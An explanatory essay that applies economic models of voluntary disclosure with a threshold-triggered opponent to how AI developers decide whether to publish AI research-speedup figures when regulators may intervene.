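# Regulators as threshold-triggered opponents in models of what AI developers disclose about AI acceleration

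## Speaking or staying silent about AI speedups

AI acceleration is the speeding up of AI research and development by AI systems. For example, a model may write part of its successor's code or run experiments that help engineers train it, so the company reaches the next model sooner. The companies that build the most capable systems can measure this effect on their own staff and machines, and they mostly choose how much of it to publish. Investors tend to like a high figure, but the same figure may lead a regulator who worries about AI systems building AI systems to intervene. Economists study such choices as voluntary disclosure. *Voluntary disclosure with a strategic opponent* (Wagenhofer, 1990) models a firm whose good news can provoke an adversary into harming it.

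### What a developer knows that outsiders do not

Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems build better successors, in the full form with no human involvement. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, writes in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that it has not reached the full form and that doing so is not inevitable. Other writers use the term more loosely. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, applies it to a system that improves itself "with little to no help from humans", and the blog Noahpinion notes that people often use it for any use of AI to design better AI. Large developers already do the latter, so a ban on "recursive self-improvement" could stop a hypothetical future system or much of the industry's present work, depending on how its drafters define the term. Developers today measure AI acceleration, which is a matter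 of degree.

Outsiders can partly track AI acceleration through public benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. In SWE-bench, for instance, a model must fix a reported bug in a real codebase. Benchmark scores measure what a model can do, but not how much it speeds up a company's research. Anthropic points out that measuring this speedup requires evidence from inside the company.

A developer's internal evidence about its speedup includes records of which merged code a model wrote, how often engineers take over from the model partway through a task, how many agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) are running at once, how the company divides its computing power, and what the staff think. None of these measures the speedup precisely. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams, and the median respondent estimated that their output was about four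 times what it would have been without AI. Anthropic expects that the true gain was somewhat lower, partly because METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, has found that software developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. A developer therefore has far more evidence than the public but can still estimate its speedup only roughly.

Developers publish information about AI speedups in system cards, indices and executives' essays. A system card is the document that a developer issues with a new model to describe its tests and risks; Anthropic set out the method of its staff poll in the card for Claude Opus 4.7. An index condenses many records into one number that the developer can publish again later. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) introduced one to track how much of the company's AI research and development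 is done by AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human in the loop. Anthropic placed its work on the scale by going through internal records, including Slack messages. Outsiders do not have those records, so they cannot reproduce the result. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* nonetheless called the figures "one of the most detailed public windows" into the industry, which suggests how little developers had disclosed before.

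Disclosures in essays are less precise. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI models now write most of the code at major AI companies, a claim too broad for a reader to check. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposes legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Such essays give investors and legislators the same information at the same time.

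### Investors and regulators

Investors put a price on the company. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, called one piece of news more favourable than another if it moves people's beliefs towards higher values whatever they believed beforehand, and showed that in a simple securities market more favourable news always leads to a higher price. Treating a high speedup as favourable news in this sense is an assumption, but a reasonable one, since a developer that gets more research out of each employee should reach the next model sooner, and investors will pay for that.

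Regulators, here including the legislators who give agencies their powers, look at the same figure for signs of danger, but their response is hard to predict. In September 2026, Ghaffary reported, President Trump dismissed fears about AI's risks as "a hoax" and rejected the idea of new rules. Within two weeks, according to Stan (2026) in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, Representative Ro Khanna was planning a bill to ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist, with criminal penalties. The November elections then gave Democrats majorities in both houses of Congress. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, think that voters appear to have given lawmakers a mandate to address AI, but that the shape of the effort is still unclear. A developer deciding whether to publish therefore has to guess how both officials and the market will react.

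Rivals read the figure too, and may copy the methods behind it or spend more to catch up.

### Why silence counts as bad news

If investors are the only audience and there is no regulator, a company with a disappointing figure cannot stay silent and have investors assume an average one. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom both showed that investors read silence as bad news, so in the end every type of firm discloses. Economists call this argument unraveling.

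Suppose a developer's speedup can be at any of five levels, all equally likely. If investors knew the level, they would value the company at 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100. The developer knows its level and can publish it or say nothing, but it cannot lie. If all five types stayed silent, investors would pay the average, 60, so the types worth 80 and 100 would do better by publishing. Investors can work this out, so they conclude that a silent firm is worth 20, 40 or 60, and they pay 40. The type worth 60 then does better by publishing too, which lowers the average for silent firms to 30.

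| Types still silent | What investors pay a silent firm | Types that gain by publishing |
|---|---|---|
| 20, 40, 60, 80, 100 | 60 | 80 and 100 |
| 20, 40, 60 | 40 | 60 |
| 20, 40 | 30 | 40 |
| 20 | 20 | none |

All of this goes on in the players' heads and need take no time. The last row describes an equilibrium, which is a set of strategies and beliefs in which no player gains by changing course and the beliefs fit what the players do. The first row does not, because two of the silent types would rather speak. (The type worth 20 gets 20 whether it speaks or not, so its silence gives everything away.)

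The argument does not depend on the particular numbers, because any silent group of two or more types has a member worth more than the group's average, and that member has a reason to disclose. Milgrom's proof, which he credits in essence to Grossman, applies the same fact differently. A firm that is free to publish never accepts less than its true worth, and investors who judge correctly on average cannot pay more than true worth overall, so each firm must get exactly its true worth.

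Vague statements do not help the firm either, because buyers assume the worst that is consistent with what the seller has told them. Milgrom calls this attitude "extreme skepticism". Grossman imagines a seller of boxes that can each hold up to 100 apples. If the seller promises at least six on the label, buyers conclude that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written seven. By the same logic, a developer that announced a figure of "more than 80%" would convince its readers of 80%. Grossman found it remarkable that the result holds even for a monopolist, who has no competitor with a better product.

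The argument needs three premises: disclosures are truthful, they cost nothing, and the audience knows that the firm has the information.

On truthfulness, Grossman has in mind facts that a third party can check afterwards, such as the weight of a diamond. His counterexample is a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which nobody can check because nobody knows what "best" means. Speedup claims fall between the two. The share of merged code that a model wrote is fairly close to the diamond's weight, at least for someone with access to the codebase, while a claim that researchers work four times faster is more like the doctor's. A developer that wants outsiders to believe either claim may have to pay an auditor, and this cost violates the second premise.

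Investors can infer much less from a developer's silence if they cannot tell whether it has measured its speedup, because it may have no figure to disclose. Anthropic has said it will publish its new measures regularly, which removes some of this doubt in its own case. If it skipped an edition, readers would suspect that it had the number and disliked it.

Milgrom also analyses a variant that fits AI developers fairly well. A salesman has many pieces of data, but the buyer can take in only a few. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer correctly assumes that anything left out is no more favourable than the worst item reported. Readers of a system card would do well to assume the same, because the developer chooses what to report from dozens of possible measures.

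Even where the premises hold, people may not be suspicious enough of silence for the argument to work. Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the game in a laboratory. A sender learned a number and either reported it truthfully or withheld it, and a receiver then guessed the number. Senders earned more when the guess was high, receivers when it was accurate. Participants played 45 rounds, switching roles at random. Senders withheld more often than the theory predicts, most receivers guessed too high when they heard nothing, and practice did not correct this. When the experimenters told receivers what fraction of senders had reported at each number, receivers improved and senders disclosed more. Telling receivers only the average disclosed number had no effect. Professional investors with their own money at stake may be harder to fool than laboratory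 subjects, but the experiment is a reason to expect some profitable silence in any real market.

### When strong news also brings a penalty

Unraveling begins with the firms that have the strongest news, because they have the most to gain by disclosing it. What do those firms do if strong news also brings a penalty?

In this version of the five-type example, a regulator acts against any developer whose capability it believes is at or above a threshold, K, of 70. The developer then loses a regulatory cost, C, of 35, in the same units as firm value. A developer worth 80 now keeps 80 − 35 = 45 if it publishes. If every developer stays silent, investors pay 60 and the regulator also believes 60, so the regulator does not act and the developer keeps 60. The type worth 80 therefore no longer wants to speak at the first step, but the type worth 100 still does, since it would keep 100 − 35 = 65.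 Whether the remaining types then also disclose or stay silent in equilibrium depends on K and C.

The example puts capability and firm value on one scale. *Costly Disclosures in a Voluntary Disclosure Model with an Opponent* (Suijs, 1999) does the same. Using one scale is harmless as long as more capability always makes the firm more valuable.

Silence is also harder to interpret when the developer has a second audience. Investors suspect a silent developer of hiding a low speedup, while a regulator who was the only reader would suspect a high one, because the developer wants to look weak to a regulator. Milgrom had already named a regulated firm and a regulator as possible players in his game, but his decisionmaker is a single audience whom the firm wants to push in one direction. When investors and a regulator read the same disclosures, a silent firm could be hiding either kind of news,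 so neither reader can safely assume the worst.

Suijs, who restates Wagenhofer's model, describes the opponent as someone "like a competing firm" and suggests research spending, production costs or product quality as the private information. Putting an AI regulator in the competitor's place extends the model to governments, which Wagenhofer did not have in mind, and the fit has to be tested. A competitor attacks when it expects to profit, while an agency needs legal powers and often a political occasion to act. Regulation also does not always cost a developer money on balance. Amodei himself is asking for speed limits, and a limit that binds every rival may cost the company that asks for it little.

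Governments, unlike competitors, can also order a firm to speak. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, reported in October on a framework from Americans for Responsible Innovation that would do this for the use of AI in developing new models. *Disclosure policy choices under regulatory threat* (Suijs and Wielhouwer, 2019) models a similar threat, in which firms publish more to head off stricter disclosure rules, mostly just enough to succeed. The regulator in that model backs down when firms speak, whereas the regulator in the five-type example acts because of what a firm has told it. An AI developer in late 2026 could plausibly face both kinds of regulator.

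## The disclosure game with an opponent who acts at a threshold

In the first step of the five-type example, with a threshold of 70 and a regulatory cost of 35, only the type worth 100 still wanted to publish. After it publishes, the four silent types are worth 50 on average. The type worth 60 then publishes and keeps its full 60, because the regulator doesn't act below the threshold. The remaining types, worth 20, 40 and 80, average about 46.7. The type worth 40 gains from being valued at 46.7, and the type worth 80 would keep only 45 if it published, so neither publishes.

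| Types still silent | What readers think a silent firm is worth | Types that gain by publishing |
|---|---|---|
| 20, 40, 60, 80, 100 | 60 | 100, which keeps 65 |
| 20, 40, 60, 80 | 50 | 60, which keeps 60 |
| 20, 40, 80 | 46.7 | none |

Unraveling therefore stops with the two weakest types and the second strongest still silent. The regulator estimates a silent developer at 46.7, well below 70, and does nothing. This split pattern of silence is general in Wagenhofer's model, where a firm that publishes some news and withholds the rest always withholds news from the bottom of the scale and news from the threshold upwards.

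### The players and their payoffs

In 1999, Suijs restated Wagenhofer's model, adding only a verification cost that the firm pays on every disclosure, whatever the news.

The players are a firm, the investors who price it, and an opponent who reads the firm's disclosures and can take an action that costs the firm money. All three are risk neutral, meaning they care only about average outcomes. The firm knows a number, y, while the other two know only how likely each value of y is. As in the five-type example, y is also the firm's value if the opponent doesn't act. Suijs points out that y has to be a single number, so it cannot contain news about both quality and costs. If a developer has both a speedup figure and a set of safety test results, the model can include only one of them.

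The firm moves first and must either publish y exactly or say nothing. Investors and the opponent see the same thing and form the same estimate of y. If the firm has published, the estimate is y itself. If it has not, the estimate is the silence price, P, which is the average y of all the types that would have stayed silent. The opponent acts if the estimate is at or above its threshold, K. Its action costs the firm C, which investors subtract from the price.

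| What the firm does | Estimate | Firm's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes y below K | y | y |
| Publishes y at or above K | y | y − C |
| Stays silent, and P is below K | P | P |
| Stays silent, and P is at or above K | P | P − C |

The firm stays silent when silence pays more than publishing. Suijs writes this as a condition on N, the set of types that say nothing:

N = { y : y − b(y)·C < P − b(P)·C }

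Here b equals 1 if the number in its brackets is at least K, and 0 otherwise. N appears directly on the left side of this condition and also enters the right side through P, which is the average over N. In equilibrium, if readers assume the silent group's average when they see silence, exactly the members of that group want to be silent. If N is empty, the firm publishes whatever it knows, and this is a full disclosure equilibrium. If some types publish and others do not, it is a partial disclosure equilibrium.

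The opponent in this game acts on its best estimate of y, without considering how likely it is that the firm has passed the threshold. It has only one action, of fixed severity. Both simplifications affect the results considerably, and the first is the more questionable of the two when the opponent is a government.

### Why full disclosure is always an equilibrium

If every type publishes, readers never observe silence, so the model allows them any belief about a silent firm, since no observation could contradict it. Full disclosure is an equilibrium if at least one such belief makes silence unattractive to every type.

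When investors are the only audience, readers can deter firms from staying silent by taking a silent firm for the weakest type. With two audiences, the worst type is the one with the lowest payoff once the opponent's reaction is counted. A firm of value y that publishes gets y if the opponent does not act and y − C if it does. The lowest payoff therefore belongs either to the weakest type or to the type at the threshold K, which has the least value of the types that bear C. If C is smaller than K and the scale starts at zero, the weakest type does worst, and readers deter everyone from silence by taking a silent firm for that type. If C is larger than K, the type at the threshold does worst, and readers can deter everyone by taking a silent firm for that type instead. Investors then price the silent firm at K − C, and the opponent acts. No type does worse than that by publishing, so no type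 gains from silence.

Full disclosure remains an equilibrium even though silence could hide either weak or dangerous news. The two readers need only respond to silence with one shared belief that is bad enough for the firm, and such a belief always exists.

Readers may not hold this belief in practice. Suijs (2001), in *Voluntary Disclosure and Risk Sharing*, studied a different game in which a single investor chooses between two firms and an outside project, and each firm knows its own return but not whether it is the better firm. Full disclosure is an equilibrium there too if the investor can commit in advance to treating silence as a bad sign. But suppose one firm discloses and the investor recognises its return as the lower of the two possible ones. The silent firm cannot be worse and may be better, so the investor does best to back it, and without the commitment full disclosure can fail.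 The investors in Wagenhofer's model have no such reason to favour a silent firm, since they simply pay what they believe a firm is worth. But their suspicion is still a belief about something that never happens in equilibrium, so it is hard to know whether real investors share it.

### Why total silence never is

Suppose instead that no type publishes. Some firm would then gain by publishing. Readers learn nothing from silence, so they estimate every firm's y as m, the average of all types. If m is below K, the opponent leaves silent firms alone and each gets m. A firm whose y lies between m and K can then get more than m by publishing, without provoking the opponent. If m is at or above K, the opponent acts against every silent firm. Any firm with y above m then gains by publishing, since it loses C either way.

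The first case requires types between the average and the threshold, so the model lets y take any value in an interval. The five-type example has no type between its average of 60 and its threshold of 70. If the regulatory cost were 50 instead of 35, the type worth 100 would get only 50 by publishing, the type worth 60 would gain nothing by it, and all five could stay silent. Real speedup figures vary finely enough that an interval is the better assumption.

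### Why the firm hides two separate ranges

For any given silence payoff, the types that prefer silence to publishing fall into two ranges. A firm below K gets y if it publishes, so the first range runs from the bottom of the scale up to some cutoff. A firm at or above K gets y − C if it publishes, so the second range runs from K up to a higher cutoff.

The first step in explaining why a partial equilibrium needs both stretches is to show that the opponent leaves silent firms alone. If it acted against them, each would get P − C. Firms at or above K would then stay silent only if they were worth less than P, and firms below K only if they were worth less than P − C. Every silent firm would therefore be worth less than P, which is impossible because P is their average value.

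If only firms at or above K were silent, their average would be at least K and the opponent would act, which the last paragraph excluded. If only weak firms were silent, the silent group would be everything below P, again with an average less than P, and unraveling would continue to the bottom. Silence can therefore last only if both strong and weak firms stay silent. Suijs explains that an opponent who observes silence cannot tell whether the firm has bad news or is trying to avoid the cost.

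The weak and strong firms in the silent group depend on each other. Weak firms pull the group's average below the threshold, which keeps the regulator from acting against the strong ones, and strong firms raise the price that investors pay for the weak ones. This requires no agreement between firms. A developer with a disappointing speedup stays silent because disclosing it would lower its own price, but its silence also helps keep the regulator from acting against a developer whose speedup would trigger intervention if disclosed.

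Such a mixture does not always exist. Suijs describes partial disclosure equilibria in Wagenhofer's model as possible but infrequent, since they depend on the relation between K and C. If C is too small, strong firms would rather pay it than be priced with weak ones, and the mixture is no longer an equilibrium.

### A worked case

Let y be equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and set the threshold K = 0.6 and C = 0.45. A developer that publishes a figure just below 0.6 keeps nearly 0.6, while one that publishes exactly 0.6 keeps 0.15. Above the threshold the payoff rises with y again, but it reaches only 0.55 at y = 1, so a developer gains most by publishing a figure just below the threshold.

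In a partial equilibrium, firms from 0 to P and from K to P + C stay silent. A firm at P + C is indifferent between publishing and staying silent, because publishing leaves it with exactly P. Investors must be right on average, so we can find P by setting what they overpay for weak silent firms equal to what they underpay for strong silent ones.

- Investors overpay a weak firm by P − y. This excess falls steadily from P, for the firm worth nothing, to zero, for the firm worth P. Added up over all weak silent firms it comes to P²/2.
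- Investors underpay a strong firm by y − P. This shortfall rises steadily from K − P, at the threshold, to C, at the upper cutoff. Added up over all strong silent firms it comes to (C² − (K − P)²)/2.

Setting the two equal gives

P² + (K − P)² = C²

and multiplying out gives the quadratic 2P² − 2KP + K² − C² = 0. With these numbers it becomes 2P² − 1.2P + 0.1575 = 0, which has two solutions, P ≈ 0.406 and P ≈ 0.194. They add up to 0.6 because the equation stays the same if P and K − P change places. The form with the squares also makes it easy to see when there is no solution. The left side is smallest when P is half of K, so C has to be at least K/√2, or about 0.424 here.

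Suppose P = 0.406. The firm withholds everything below 0.406, publishes from there up to 0.6, withholds from 0.6 up to 0.856, and publishes everything better. The withheld band is the range from 0.6 to 0.856, where the news is at or just above the threshold. We can test whether this is an equilibrium by comparing what each type gets from publishing and from withholding.

| y | Payoff from publishing | Payoff from silence | Choice |
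|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.406 | silent |
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.406 | silent |
| 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.406 | publish |
| 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.406 | publish |
| 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.406 | silent |
| 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.406 | silent |
| 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.406 | publish |
| 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.406 | publish |

No type wants to switch, and the readers' beliefs are consistent with what the firms do. The weak silent firms cover 0.406 of the scale and average 0.203, while the withheld band covers 0.256 and averages 0.728. Together they average 0.406, which is below the opponent's threshold of 0.6, so the opponent doesn't act when a firm stays silent.

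The weak news that a firm publishes here lies between 0.406 and 0.6, which is below the threshold but middling on the full scale. The firm hides the weakest news, about the bottom two fifths of the scale. So the summary "weak news and very strong news come out, news in between stays hidden" is misleading about the weak news. A developer whose AI tools had barely sped up its research would say nothing, just as it would if the speedup were somewhat above the threshold.

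About 66% of all types stay silent, and about 39% of those are above the threshold. The opponent leaves them all alone because it acts only if the average silent type is above the threshold. An opponent that intervened whenever a firm had at least a one-in-three chance of being above the threshold would act against every silent firm, which would break this equilibrium.

The firm's payoff also drops sharply at 0.6. A type at 0.599 publishes and gets 0.599, while a type at 0.600 hides and gets 0.406. The model takes y as given, but a developer that could influence its y, for instance by choosing which of several measures to report, would have a strong reason to keep it just below 0.6.

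### Three equilibria

The other solution, P = 0.194, is also an equilibrium. The firm withholds news below 0.194 and from 0.600 to 0.644, and publishes the rest. Because readers value a silent firm at only 0.194, most firms above the threshold do better by publishing and taking the loss. For example, a firm at 0.65 keeps 0.20 if it publishes and gets 0.194 if it stays silent. The third equilibrium is full disclosure, in which readers value a silent firm at zero. Even a firm exactly at the threshold then publishes, because it keeps 0.15 after losing 0.45 and would get zero by staying silent.

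| | Full disclosure | P = 0.194 | P = 0.406 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld below the threshold | nothing | 0 to 0.194 | 0 to 0.406 |
| Withheld from the threshold up | nothing | 0.600 to 0.644 | 0.600 to 0.856 |
| Share of types that stay silent | 0% | 24% | 66% |
| Chance that the opponent acts | 40% | 36% | 14% |
| Firm's average payoff | 0.320 | 0.340 | 0.435 |

A firm with the same threshold and cost can thus publish everything or stay silent two times out of three, depending only on how people interpret silence.

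Disclosure games without an opponent also have many equilibria, but economists have a good reason to discard most of them, which Ueeda (2001) explains in *Does manager voluntarily disclose private information?* In the discarded equilibria, buyers bid nothing for goods that a seller has truthfully shown to be valuable, merely because they did not expect that seller to disclose. Buyers who have seen proof of the goods' value would not do this, and requiring sensible beliefs leaves only full disclosure. The same requirement does not rule out the equilibria at 0.194 and 0.406, because everyone in them believes truthful disclosures and values silence at the correct average for those who stay silent.

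Other considerations can still separate the three, such as what happens if readers are slightly wrong. Suppose readers start with some price for silence, and each type of firm responds as well as it can. Readers then correct the price to the average of the firms that are now silent, and the process repeats.

| Round | Start at 0.18 | Start at 0.20 | Start at 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.165 | 0.205 | 0.466 |
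| 2 | 0.126 | 0.214 | 0.445 |
| 3 | 0.063 | 0.227 | 0.432 |
| 5 | 0.016 | 0.271 | 0.418 |
| 10 | 0.000 | 0.375 | 0.408 |

The equilibrium at 0.194 is fragile because it lasts only if readers price silence at exactly that value. A starting price of 0.18 leads to full disclosure, while 0.20 leads to 0.406. Near 0.194, a slightly higher price draws enough strong firms into the silent group to raise its average by more than the original error. Near 0.406, an overestimate brings in firms whose average does not justify the higher price, so the price falls back. Full disclosure also withstands small errors. If readers paid 0.05 for silence, only firms worth less than 0.05 would stay silent, and readers would soon pay less.

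One column starts at 0.50, the price readers would pay if they had not thought about why a firm was silent. With investors as the only audience, unraveling begins there, and the price halves at every step (0.50, 0.25, 0.125 and so on) toward zero. With the opponent present, the same reasoning takes the price from 0.50 to 0.466 to 0.445, and it settles at 0.406. Readers who begin without suspicion and become more sophisticated thus arrive at partial disclosure.

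A second consideration is that firms would choose the equilibrium with a silence price of 0.406 if they could influence which one came about. In each equilibrium, a type gets the higher of its payoff from publishing and the silence price, so a higher silence price never hurts any type. Every type therefore does at least as well at 0.406 as in the other two equilibria. Investors break even in all three. The opponent does worst at 0.406 by its own standard, because it fails to act against about 64% of the firms it would have acted against if it had known their true values.

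The outcome also depends on what readers are used to. If they are used to full publication, they assume the worst of a silent firm, so firms keep disclosing fully. If silence is normal, readers have little reason to treat a silent developer as the worst case, and the market is more likely to settle at 0.406. AI speedup figures look closer to the second situation, since developers had published few of them before 2026. Regular publication could in principle move readers towards the first.

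### What people do in experiments

Theory allows both full and partial disclosure. *Experimental tests of disclosure with an opponent* (King and Wallin, 1995) used experimental markets to see which one people play. In King and Wallin's earlier markets, a manager received an asset, sometimes learned its value, and chose whether to disclose it before investors bid. The 1995 markets added an opponent. Partial disclosure described the participants' behaviour better than full disclosure did, which is consistent with Wagenhofer's theory.

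King and Wallin's markets are the most direct evidence for the model. They tested how managers and investors behave when they know how an opponent will react. But as Ackert, Church and Sankar (1998) point out in *Voluntary Disclosure under Imperfect Competition*, King and Wallin set the opponent's reaction in the rules, so the markets could not test whether a person or agency in that position would react that way.

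A second question is whether the opponent caused the silence, because people may also fail to disclose for other reasons. Evidence from markets without an opponent supports King and Wallin. Their earlier experiments supported full disclosure when investors knew that the manager was informed and the manager could not lie. Ueeda ran 16 markets, each with one seller and three buyers who submitted sealed bids, and sellers usually disclosed completely, even when they had the worst possible news. When Ueeda allowed lying, sellers overstated their goods and buyers discounted the claims by about the right amount. If people disclose nearly everything without an opponent and only part of it with one, the opponent is the natural explanation.

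The evidence from markets without an opponent is more mixed than this, though. Ueeda doubted some earlier papers that had reported full disclosure, and ran new markets partly for that reason. The experiment by Jin and colleagues also had no opponent, and it found much more silence than theory predicts. Benndorf, Kübler and Normann (2025), in *Information Unraveling and Limited Depth of Reasoning*, note that many experiments have documented incomplete unraveling, and that researchers have suggested a simple cause, which is that senders do not think through enough steps of the argument. Some of the silence in King and Wallin's markets may have had the same cause.

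An experimenter can in principle tell the two explanations apart by how disclosure varies with the news. If people merely reason too few steps, silence should be most common at the bottom of the scale and become rarer as the news improves, with no break at K. If they are avoiding the opponent, disclosure should rise towards K, drop sharply there and rise again for the very best news. The total amount of disclosure cannot separate the two explanations, because both predict some silence.

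The two causes can also work together. If readers are too generous to silent firms, as the receivers in Jin and colleagues' experiment were, the price they pay silent firms rises and the withheld band widens by the same amount. In the worked case, if readers paid 0.45 instead of 0.406, firms would stay silent up to 0.90 instead of 0.856. The opponent would still believe 0.45 and still not act.

Ackert and colleagues ran an experiment with a real person as the opponent. A manager who might know the cost of production chose whether to reveal it to a rival, and both then decided how much to produce. When the whole industry had the same cost, news of a high cost would discourage the rival from producing, and managers revealed the highest cost 81% of the time but the lowest only 33% of the time. When the rival knew that the manager was informed, theory predicted full disclosure, but managers revealed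 the cost only 38% of the time.

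## The regulator as the opponent

A competitor's threshold is the level at which attacking becomes profitable. A regulator earns nothing by acting against a developer, so its threshold has to come from the harm it expects to prevent. This changes how it interprets a developer's silence.

### Where the threshold comes from

Let H(y) be the harm that a regulator would prevent by acting against a developer with capability y, and let A measure the downsides of acting, which include the legal work, the benefits the public loses while a model is off the market, and the political damage from offending an industry. The regulator acts when the harm it expects to prevent is at least A.

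If the developer has published y, the regulator knows H(y) and compares it with A. As long as harm rises with capability, the two are equal at one level, the threshold K. A regulator therefore responds to published figures as Wagenhofer's opponent does.

If the developer is silent, the regulator averages the harm over all the types that might be silent, and the result depends on how harm grows with capability. Suppose harm is proportional to capability, so that H(y) = h·y. Expected harm is then h times the average capability, and the regulator acts when that average is at least K = A/h. With h = 10 and A = 6, K is 0.6. This regulator treats a silent group split evenly between 0.2 and 0.8 the same as a developer that has published 0.5, because the average is the same. Wagenhofer's opponent also responds only to the average. This is a reasonable assumption for a competitor, whose profit from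 entering a market plausibly rises roughly in proportion to the market's value.

Now suppose harm is catastrophic if a developer's capability is at or above K and negligible otherwise, so that acting prevents a loss of D only in the first case. If p is the probability that a silent developer is at or above K, the regulator acts when p·D ≥ A, or p ≥ A/D, where A is the cost of acting. The average capability of silent firms no longer matters. The trigger is 25% when the loss is four times the cost of acting, and 1% when it is a hundred times that cost.

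In the worked case, with K = 0.6 and C = 0.45, the main partial equilibrium has a silence price of 0.406, and about 39% of silent firms are above the line. The fragile one has a silence price of 0.194, and about 18% of silent firms are above the line. A regulator who acts when the probability that a silent firm is above the line reaches 25% therefore eliminates the main equilibrium but not the fragile one. A trigger below 18% eliminates both.

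The fragile equilibrium does little to help a developer that wants to stay silent. If a regulator adopted the 25% trigger in a market that had settled at 0.406, each silent firm would be left with 0.406 − 0.45 = −0.044, and even the weakest firm would publish. Readers who had never thought about silence would value a silent firm at 0.50 and see a 40% chance of danger, so the regulator would act and a silent firm would keep 0.05. Every firm above the threshold would then publish, because publishing leaves it at least 0.15. Only firms worth less than 0.05 would stay silent, so the regulator would stop acting on silence, and ordinary unraveling would lead the remaining firms to publish.

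Between the two extremes, harm can rise faster than capability without jumping. The table shows whether the main equilibrium holds for several such curves. Each row uses a cost of acting at which the regulator would act against a published figure of 0.6 but not a lower one.

| Harm at capability y | Cost of acting | Expected harm from a silent firm | Regulator acts on silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| y | 0.600 | 0.406 | no |
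| y² | 0.360 | 0.241 | no |
| y⁴ | 0.130 | 0.119 | no |
| y⁵ | 0.078 | 0.088 | yes |
| 1 from 0.6 upwards, otherwise 0 | 0.250 | 0.387 | yes |

The equilibrium holds until harm grows with about the fifth power of capability. A regulator who is merely more worried about strong developers than about weak ones therefore doesn't break it. The regulator's concern has to rise almost abruptly at some level of capability.

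People disagree about whether the harm from AI acceleration rises sharply at some point. If a faster developer simply leaves everyone less time to prepare, harm may rise fairly smoothly. If the danger begins when a model can build its successor without people, there is such a point, and Amodei, who calls full recursive self-improvement dangerous, thinks AI systems may be able to cross it in the near future. A regulator who shares his view should care about the probability that a silent developer is near that point. If the feared loss is large enough, even a small probability is enough to justify intervening.

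In one recent case of government intervention, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic on June 12, 2026 to block foreign nationals from using two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, a note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls this the first known use of export controls of this kind. The government's concern seemed to be a possible jailbreak, a way of tricking a model into bypassing its safeguards, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says Trump administration lifted restrictions*. Anthropic replied that a "narrow potential jailbreak" did not justify recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users. The government lifted the restrictions within three weeks.

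This looks more like a probability trigger than an average trigger, because officials acted on something that might go wrong. But they were worried about safeguards, and the worry did not come from a figure Anthropic had chosen to publish. The case shows that a US agency can impose a large C quickly, but it is much weaker evidence of how an agency would interpret a missing speedup figure.

### If silence itself triggers action

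A regulator could go further and act against every silent developer, whatever it believes about them. If disclosure costs nothing, full disclosure is then the only equilibrium.

1. Suppose some types stay silent, and let P be their average value. Since the regulator acts, each of them keeps P − C.
2. A type worth y that publishes keeps y if it is below K and y − C if it is not. Either way it keeps at least y − C.
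3. A type therefore prefers silence only if y − C is less than P − C, which means that y is less than P.
4. So every silent type is worth less than the average of the silent types, which is impossible. Nobody stays silent.

The proof doesn't use the uniform distribution or the particular values of K and C. A developer can no longer avoid the regulatory cost by staying silent, and the only remaining question is how investors will price its silence.

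Full disclosure can also hold when readers are less suspicious of silent firms. In the worked case without this rule, readers had to value a silent firm at zero to deter every type from staying silent. If the regulator always acts on silence, readers can value a silent firm at anything up to 0.45, because the regulator's action lowers the firm's payoff by 0.45, to zero or less.

Step 2 fails if disclosure costs money. A developer that has to pay an auditor V to make its figure credible keeps y − V if the regulator does not act and y − C − V if it does, so a type above the threshold may prefer to lose C without also paying the auditor. Suijs found such an equilibrium. With K = 0.6, V = 0.1 and C = 0.8, firms from 0.6 to 0.8 stay silent and everyone else publishes. Readers can tell that the silent firms are above the threshold, so the regulator acts, but those firms save the auditor's fee.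 Weak firms pay the fee to show that they are harmless and avoid losing 0.8.

A threat to act on silence also has to be believable. If every firm above the threshold publishes, a firm that says nothing is probably weak, and a regulator who weighs harm against cost would rather leave it alone. A government can solve this by passing a law that requires officials to act when a figure is missing. Without such a law, a developer could reasonably doubt that an agency would go to court over a number the developer was never required to publish.

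### Compulsion, announced thresholds and irreversible action

Most governments would rather demand the figure than punish a developer for withholding it. Unlike a competitor, a regulator with the right powers can demand a developer's internal records, and it need not share them with investors. If the regulator already knows y, a developer above the threshold loses C whether it publishes or not. Publishing then affects only what investors believe, so the unraveling argument applies again. Confidential reporting to an agency could therefore lead to more public disclosure, provided that the agency acts on what it learns.

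Voluntary access gives outsiders much less information. According to Freedom Bunker, METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that perhaps 80% of the increase came from AI doing AI research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator Mowshowitz thinks that developers who promised evaluators the same access as employees have fallen short partly because they have intellectual property to protect. Developers would have that worry about rivals even if no regulator existed. They may also publish to avoid being compelled to, as firms do in the model by Suijs and Wielhouwer.

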